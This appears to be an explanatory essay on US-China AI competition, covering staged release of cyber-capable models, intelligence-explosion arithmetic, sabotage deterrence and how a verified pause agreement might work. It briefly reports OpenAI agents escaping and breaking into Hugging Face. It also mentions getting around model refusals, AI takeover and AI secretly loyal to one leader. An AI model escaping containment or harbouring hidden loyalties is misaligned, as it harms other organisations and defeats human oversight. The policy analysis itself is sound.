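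People can also change the order of arrival without giving any country a lead. Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if 100 talented people joined AI safety and another 100 joined AI development, in *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015*, published by Open Philanthropy (2015), a foundation that funded AI safety research. He thought the result would be clearly good, because safety was by far the smaller field. If safety had 100 researchers and development had 10,000, the newcomers would double the safety field but enlarge development by only 1%. The safety field has grown since 2015, so an extra 100 people would make less difference now.

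### Did defenders benefit from early access to hacking models?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to give cyber defenders a head start over attackers. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in widely used software. Their exclusive access ended in June with the model's general release.

When Anthropic announced the programme, it said that over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. Later that month, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws found with the model. That is a lot for a few weeks' work, but the number of repairs doesn't show how many attacks they prevented, and some flaws are far more useful to an attacker than others.

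OpenAI set different limits on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as a critical cybersecurity risk. In September, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities. The version OpenAI released more widely refuses advanced hacking requests. This lets the company sell the model while defenders work with the stronger version, but their head start depends on the refusals, because anyone who finds a reliable way around them gets the stronger abilities immediately.

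The length of defenders' head start depends on whom they are trying to beat. OpenAI had a model similar to Mythos, GPT-5.5, within weeks, but it could still monitor its customers and block them. Attackers gain more from a comparable open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it once it is released. If Chinese models match Mythos around March 2027, as projected, the head start will have lasted about 11 months from April 2026.

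Time alone doesn't make software safe. If defenders repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month, the share left over is

(1 − monthly repair rate)^months

| Flaws repaired each month | Left after 2 months | Left after 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of those remaining | 90% | 57% |
| 20% of those remaining | 64% | 9% |

The repair rates are invented, but the example shows that a slow defender can waste even a long lead. Users also have to install each repair, and until they do, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the flaw was and exploit it. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment that they rarely update, so they may benefit much later than users of a browser that updates itself.

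The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents exposed another gap in this strategy. Limiting who can use a model doesn't stop it from causing harm if its developer can't contain it, so the strategy requires good laboratory security as well as trusted customers.

Nielsen's examples show why defensive technology isn't always reassuring to a rival. A missile shield protects the country that builds it, but it may also make that country more willing to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. If the US government's brief ban on giving Mythos to foreigners had lasted, American defenders might have been able to repair their systems while foreign defenders fell behind.

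Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a similar worry about nuclear weapons. AI that could find a rival's hidden missiles and submarines would help a country defend itself, but it would also help that country destroy them in a first strike. If the rival feared this, it might put its forces on higher alert and have less time to recognise a false alarm.

Staged release probably works best for software. A company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas even a quickly designed vaccine needs testing, manufacturing and distribution. A few months of early access may therefore help defenders much less against AI that helps people make biological weapons. Keeping such a model private would give defenders time to prepare, but they would need much longer than they do for software.

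### Does the first arrival end the danger?

Supporters of the proposal often assume that the danger is over once a careful country has safely built the most powerful AI. Gan gives two figures for the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause by both countries, depending on this assumption: 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger from both, and 79% if the other country continues until it finishes too.

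The two cases are identical until the first country finishes, so the world has a 93% chance of reaching that point safely in both. In the second case, the world has a 21% chance of getting through the whole period safely. Dividing 21% by 93% gives the follower's chance of finishing safely once the leader has, which is about 23%. The follower therefore has about a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe after the leader has finished safely.

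Both percentages come from Gan's scenario, in which the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. A follower that adopted the leader's safety methods would be less dangerous. A leader could share those methods without sharing the AI itself, although some might also help a rival improve its systems.

The follower can also do harm before the leader finishes. Gan looks for the constant research speed that gives the leader the best balance between catastrophe risk and delay without losing first place. At that speed, the total chance of catastrophe is 57%, with 24 percentage points from the leader's AI and 33 from the follower's. A leader concerned only with its own AI would go much more slowly, but the follower would overtake it after about 14 months.

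A leader might end the danger from a follower in several ways. Its AI could find and repair weaknesses faster than a dangerous rival system could exploit them. It could offer the follower safe AI in return for stopping. It could also use sabotage or force. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom thought that if a country refused to control nanotechnology that could destroy the natural world, and persuasion failed, other countries might have to compel it. A leader with a modest advantage would risk war by trying to compel a follower, and the United States never used its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet programme.

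Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that finishing first would give a country enough power to stop everyone else. Its AI might have to be much better than a rival's to give it overwhelming power. The first country to reach a famous milestone could have a rival close behind, and that rival could try to steal the leader's models or attack its data centres before the advantage became decisive.

They list five dangers that could each cause a catastrophe:

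- AI with the wrong goals takes control.
- People use obedient AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting ahead.
- Repeated disruption causes society to break down.
- People gradually hand so much over to AI that they lose control.

Solving alignment directly addresses only the first of these. The others can arise long after a careful country has built the first very powerful system, and the second could come from that country's own government. Alignment can also fail later, in a more capable system.

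To end the danger, a leading country must do more than make its own AI safe. It also needs a peaceful way to make other countries' systems safe, or it has to keep up its defences while those countries catch up. If it uses its whole lead to make its own AI safe, it may have little time left for either.

### Do leads widen when AI does the research?

Whether a leader could stay far enough ahead to protect everyone depends partly on what happens when AI takes over AI research. The leader might pull further ahead, or problems might slow it down while the follower catches up.

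Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this kind of recursive self-improvement in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, without more chips. The answer depends on a number they call r, which measures how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research and better software means proportionally more AI researchers, each doubling takes

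2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

This formula also shows what happens to a lead. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, and a follower six months behind makes the same advances at the same pace without copying anything. The last two columns show how much more efficient the leader's software is than the follower's.

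| r | Months taken by the first four doublings | Leader's advantage after one doubling | After four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 2 times | 4.7 times |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 2 times | 1.07 times |

The calendar lag stays at six months, but the advantage it gives becomes much larger if r is 2 and almost disappears if r is 0.5. Eth and Davidson think r could well start above 1, though it would have to fall eventually as software approached its physical limits. The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical about runaway progress, partly because good ideas become harder to find. But r already accounts for that, so it doesn't settle the question. Progress still accelerates if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of their work.

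The need to run experiments might also slow progress, even if AI researchers' ideas kept improving. A million of these researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes progress through software, better chip designs and building more chips, and considers which countries would benefit from each. Software can improve within one company in months, which favours whoever is already ahead. Building many more chips requires factories, machines and electricity, so it would take longer and involve more countries. China's industrial strength would matter more there than in a race between software researchers.

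Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the question is open, but they give several reasons why followers might keep up. If each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement, advancing the frontier becomes harder than catching up with it. The follower can also distil the leader's models. Above all, they doubt that AI companies could stop a determined government from stealing a finished model, or improve their security enough to prevent this within a few months.

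In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind, a lag equal to only about 6% of the distance the leader still has to cover. The leader covers the last half of that distance in three months, so a follower that copied nothing would fall much further behind. But copying becomes more valuable as the gap widens, so the result depends on how well the leader protects its discoveries when they are worth most.

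A widening gap would make the leader more powerful without giving it more time. In the example where r is 2, the follower is still only six months behind after four doublings. The leader also has to decide much faster. Over three months spent considering whether to pause, its software improves by less than half a doubling at the start, but by about two and a half after the fourth doubling.

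## How would other countries respond, and would an agreement do better?

A country that seeks a lead in AI for the sake of safety gives its rivals reasons to race, spy, threaten or bargain, because they can't be sure how it will use the lead. An agreement that both sides could verify might allow years of safety work instead of months. But it would need inspections that neither the United States nor China has accepted, and by late November 2026 their talks had produced no limits on AI development.

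### Why a careful lead can look like a threat

In a security dilemma, one country arms to protect itself, its rival can't be sure of the reason and arms too, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence.

AI clearly meets the second condition, since the same model can find software flaws to repair or to exploit. If the leading country keeps a finished model private, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is testing the model or preparing to use it against them. The country's government could also change at the next election, so a rival that trusts the current government still has to worry about the next one. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier than defending, and the answer may differ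 between software and biological weapons.

American officials call their country's lead in AI defensive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days earlier, the United States had tightened its chip controls again. Amodei's coalition of democracies would seek military superiority before offering to share the benefits of AI. Chinese leaders could easily see either policy as an attempt to dominate China.

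### How rivals might respond

One response is a crash programme, like the one Stalin ordered after Hiroshima. In May 2024, 19 months after the first American controls on AI chips, China set up a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip industry. It had created two similar funds before the controls, so the controls explain at most part of the spending. There is little public evidence of a comparable Chinese programme to build superintelligence, which fits Scott Alexander's view that most Chinese planners don't expect AI to become that powerful. American leaders who say the winner will take everything could help convince them that it will.

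Spying costs much less than a crash programme, so rivals have reason to steal even from a leader that isn't far ahead. Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing Google's files and the alleged mass distillation of Claude both came when the American lead was short. A promise to use the lead for safety would probably not stop rivals from stealing.

Sabotage is harder to judge, because no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which can delay a programme but can also convince the target country that it needs the weapon. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the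 attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a more determined and secret weapons programme.

Smaller countries often side with the leader. South Korea gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure and kept American military protection. In AI, the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. China is much less likely to accept a junior position, since it has its own frontier developers and a market large enough to support them.

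China can also respond by bargaining, without matching American models. It supplies most of the world's gallium and germanium, which some chips require, and it had suspended until late November 2026 a ban on selling them to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new American chip rules.

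A country can combine these responses. After 1945, the Soviet Union ran a crash programme to build an atomic bomb and spied on the American programme while negotiating over the Baruch Plan.

### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals could threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking a decisive lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

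Suppose China sees that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the project succeeds, the United States could dominate China. If the project loses control of its AI, China may suffer along with everyone else. Either outcome gives China a strong reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reason if their positions were reversed.

Hendrycks and his colleagues think a rival could sabotage a country's bid for AI dominance by recruiting insiders to spoil a training run, attacking the computers that control a data centre's power and cooling, or bombing the building. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. If both countries know this, neither should expect to finish a bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already exists. To keep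 it stable, they recommend that countries agree on how a conflict would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to distinguish ordinary AI projects from bids for dominance.

If they are right, a long lead is dangerous for the country that has it, because its rival has more reason to attack as the leader nears a decisive advantage, even if the leader is developing AI carefully.

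Critics doubt that the threat would work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposed trigger is unclear and would come too late. The trigger is AI taking over AI research, which happens gradually and inside laboratories, so a rival might notice it too late to act, or might attack a project that was still harmless.

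Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubts that an attack would stop a project for long, because developers can keep copies of their models in several places and their researchers would still know how to build the next model. The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has a weakness, because mutual assured destruction only requires a country to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM requires it to strike first. That strike might be on the territory of a nuclear power, and the country would be acting on its estimate of what an AI system may soon be able to do.

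Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty, since a government might slow down if it saw even a moderate chance of losing data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars to sabotage. That seems plausible for a visible national project, but less so for a gradual lead built by several companies, where no single step looks like a bid for dominance. Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a race than to remove the need for an agreement.

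### Who would control a decisive lead?

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark objects to Amodei's plan, arguing that developers are closer to building AI that outperforms people at almost everything than to knowing how to control it. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark calls this one a suicide race because everyone loses if anyone, including a democracy, builds a system that nobody can control.

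Tegmark proposes that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same. Both could keep building AI tools for medicine, industry and defence, as long as people could control them. Supporters of a coalition answer that China may not see the danger, or may adopt the standards without enforcing them. Tegmark's plan needs less trust than a treaty, but it still requires both governments to believe that uncontrollable AI would harm them no matter who built it.

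If alignment succeeds and the leading country's AI does exactly what it is told, whoever gives the instructions could become extremely powerful. Aschenbrenner's worry about machines that protect a dictator also applies to an elected president who refuses to leave office. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might seize power in a democracy. It could build AI systems loyal to one leader, hide such loyalties in systems that appear neutral, or keep the most capable models for itself.

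People who favour a democratic lead reply that courts, elections and a free press limit what leaders can do, and that a coalition would divide power among several governments. They add that developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, and that the law could give legislatures and courts access to models as capable as the executive's. They also argue that if democracies don't lead, a government with far fewer limits on its power might.

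The last reply is the most persuasive, but only if someone is certain to gain a decisive lead. The other replies depend on protections that countries would have to build before the lead became decisive, because afterwards the people in charge could ignore them. Few of those protections exist, and a government in a hurry to win has little reason to limit itself.

Foreign rivals have an even harder problem, because American courts and elections don't protect them. A country can promise to be generous once it has won, but nobody could then force it to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that it can lead to war even when both sides would prefer a settlement. A coalition that wanted rivals to believe its offer to share the benefits of AI would have to hand over something valuable while those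 rivals could still resist.

### What would an agreement limit?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of what it thinks governments should do. (Greenblatt's list of plans also uses "Plan A" for a strong international agreement.) In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Had governments not acted, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

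MIRI's proposal is much stricter and would stop most frontier development immediately (Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

| | Plan A | MIRI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The United States and China | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| What stops | Frontier development, from 2035 to 2040 | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
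| What continues | Slower progress until 2035, and growth in compute | Use of existing models, and small training runs |
| How countries check | They declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and research is open | They track chips and monitor how data centres use them, with inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers |
| When it ends | 2040 | When development can continue safely, possibly decades later |

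MIRI's limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for regulating a model and a tenth of the EU's. Training DeepSeek's V3, which was only moderately large for its time, took about three times as many operations as the limit would allow. Countries would also have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored facility.

Simple arithmetic supports the number 16. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. At that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need only a month. Inspectors would therefore have to find quite small groups of chips, yet Nvidia couldn't account for about 50,000 of the processors that Megaspeed had imported. Counting new chips as they leave the factory would be far easier than tracing the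 ones already sold.

Another problem is that better methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argues that Plan A doesn't do enough to stop researchers from sharing discoveries that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The critic would keep advanced knowledge among vetted researchers, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter points out that if both governments learned of a very efficient method under this arrangement, each could run it secretly, and that governments can hide far more compute than a private group can.

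One of Plan A's authors replies that limits on publishing would also make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. The disagreement is partly about whether a breakthrough is more dangerous when anyone can copy it or when only governments know about it.

A contributor from Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, suggests restricting the supply of compute and letting methods improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter option, Plan S, meant to delay superintelligence for more than 25 years. One author concedes it might be better than Plan A.

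### How much checking would an agreement need?

Gan asks whether two rivals would voluntarily keep an agreement to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. In his scenario, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of disaster, only slightly below the 29% if the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, because the follower isn't catching up. After 36 months, the chance of disaster falls to 2.3%, provided that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.

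Each country is tempted to cheat, however. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and full control over powerful AI a further value of 4, then subtracts what each country spends on development:

value = (1 − chance of disaster) × (1 + 4 × share of control) − cost

| What happens | Chance of disaster | Country's share of control | Cost | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
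| It cheats and the rival doesn't respond | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival cheats | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without any checks, cheating always pays better than pausing, so both countries race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers cheating can start racing again. If it does so in time, the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating then has the same average value as pausing when the chance of being caught in time is

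(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would catch it only one time in three. But the less time they have, the more intensively they must monitor. At the start, when a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up, Gan puts the burden of enough monitoring at 0.86 for each country. Each gains 1.5 from avoiding the race, so the agreement is still worthwhile.

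Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret project that begins later has more compute and still only has to reach the same frozen frontier, so it catches up faster and deterring it costs more:

| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating follower would need to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
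| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out after 18.9 months. Cooperation then fails even though neither country has cheated and the visible gap between them hasn't changed. The date depends on several conditions:

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
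| The leader needs two months to resume work | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Both must do equal safety research, and inspectors check it | Month 25.5 |

Gan stops at month 31.8 in the cheaper case because the planned 36-month pause is then nearly over, and a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before work resumed. On these numbers, Plan A's 60-month pause would need cheaper checks, stronger safety terms or limits on new chips. This makes Lightcone's preference for restricting compute look better, since the time to respond shrinks mainly because compute grows.

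Gan's numbers are illustrative, and he says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Some of his other assumptions favour an agreement. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time, and few governments would accept that risk from a rival. The model also includes only the money spent on monitoring, but inspectors who can verify what a data centre is doing may also learn valuable secrets, which is one explanation for why arms control is rare.

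The threat to resume racing must also be believable. If a race carries the 80% danger in Gan's wider scenario, a country that catches its rival cheating might prefer to keep waiting, and the rival would know it. With those risks, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, safety research has not made a race less deadly by enough for the threat to be believable. Even where monitoring works, both countries might race because each expects the other to.

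Gan's assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss has the opposite effect. In his scenario, the leader would still finish first after a 36-month stop, so the follower would have much less reason to cheat if only finishing first mattered.

### Does a lead help to get an agreement?

A lead gives a country more time to respond to cheating. Gan calculates how far behind a follower must be for an agreement to start, assuming that the follower copies nothing and that monitoring is at his standard cost.

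| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Lag needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months |
| Half | 7.3 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months |

China is probably far enough behind by this measure, since it lags by six or seven months and has well under a quarter of America's compute. A follower equal to the leader would leave too little time. But if monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start even with a follower that was six months behind and had as much compute as the leader.

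But a lead also makes an agreement less attractive to the follower and gives it more to gain by cheating. In the main example, each country expects half the control if they race, and support for the agreement ends at month 18.9. If the leader expects 55%, support ends at month 10.8, and at 60% it ends at month 2.9.

History supports this concern. In 1964, President Johnson proposed a freeze on the number of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, when the United States had many more than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union refused. In 1972, when it had more land-based missile launchers than the United States, it accepted a freeze on launchers. It may have had other reasons for refusing the first proposal, such as its dislike of inspections, but it found limits easier to accept once they no longer kept it in second place.

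Japan accepted a lower limit than the United States and Britain in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of them. In return, those two countries promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. A country that is behind may therefore agree to a lower limit if it gets something in exchange, though perhaps not permanently.

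The United States could offer China chips, but they would also make it easier for China to catch up by cheating. The United States could instead share safety methods, which would be less risky, or promise not to tighten export controls further. China would probably want some guarantee that it could use the most capable systems after the pause.

The leading country may not want an agreement. When Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system for AI incidents in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A large lead makes it easier for a country to offer terms, but also to think that none are needed. The best time for a deal may be when the leader is far enough ahead to respond to cheating but close enough to its rival to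 fear a race.

### What came of the US-China dialogue?

The United States and China agreed to begin talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials thought the talks would help the United States learn about China's advances and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The chance to learn this gives the leading country a reason to take part, though it may also make China more careful about what it reveals.

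China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

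Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or which actions count as major. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

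Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI safety rules and would work together on reasonable ones. At the summit itself, he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The governments scheduled the promised exchange for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Public reporting doesn't make clear whether the exchange took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

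The incident channel could be useful even without limits on development. If an American developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the accident as an attack. Comparing tests could also help the two countries agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, which any later limit would have to define. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such duties would be much easier to agree on than a pause, but they wouldn't limit what a developer builds and uses inside its own laboratory.
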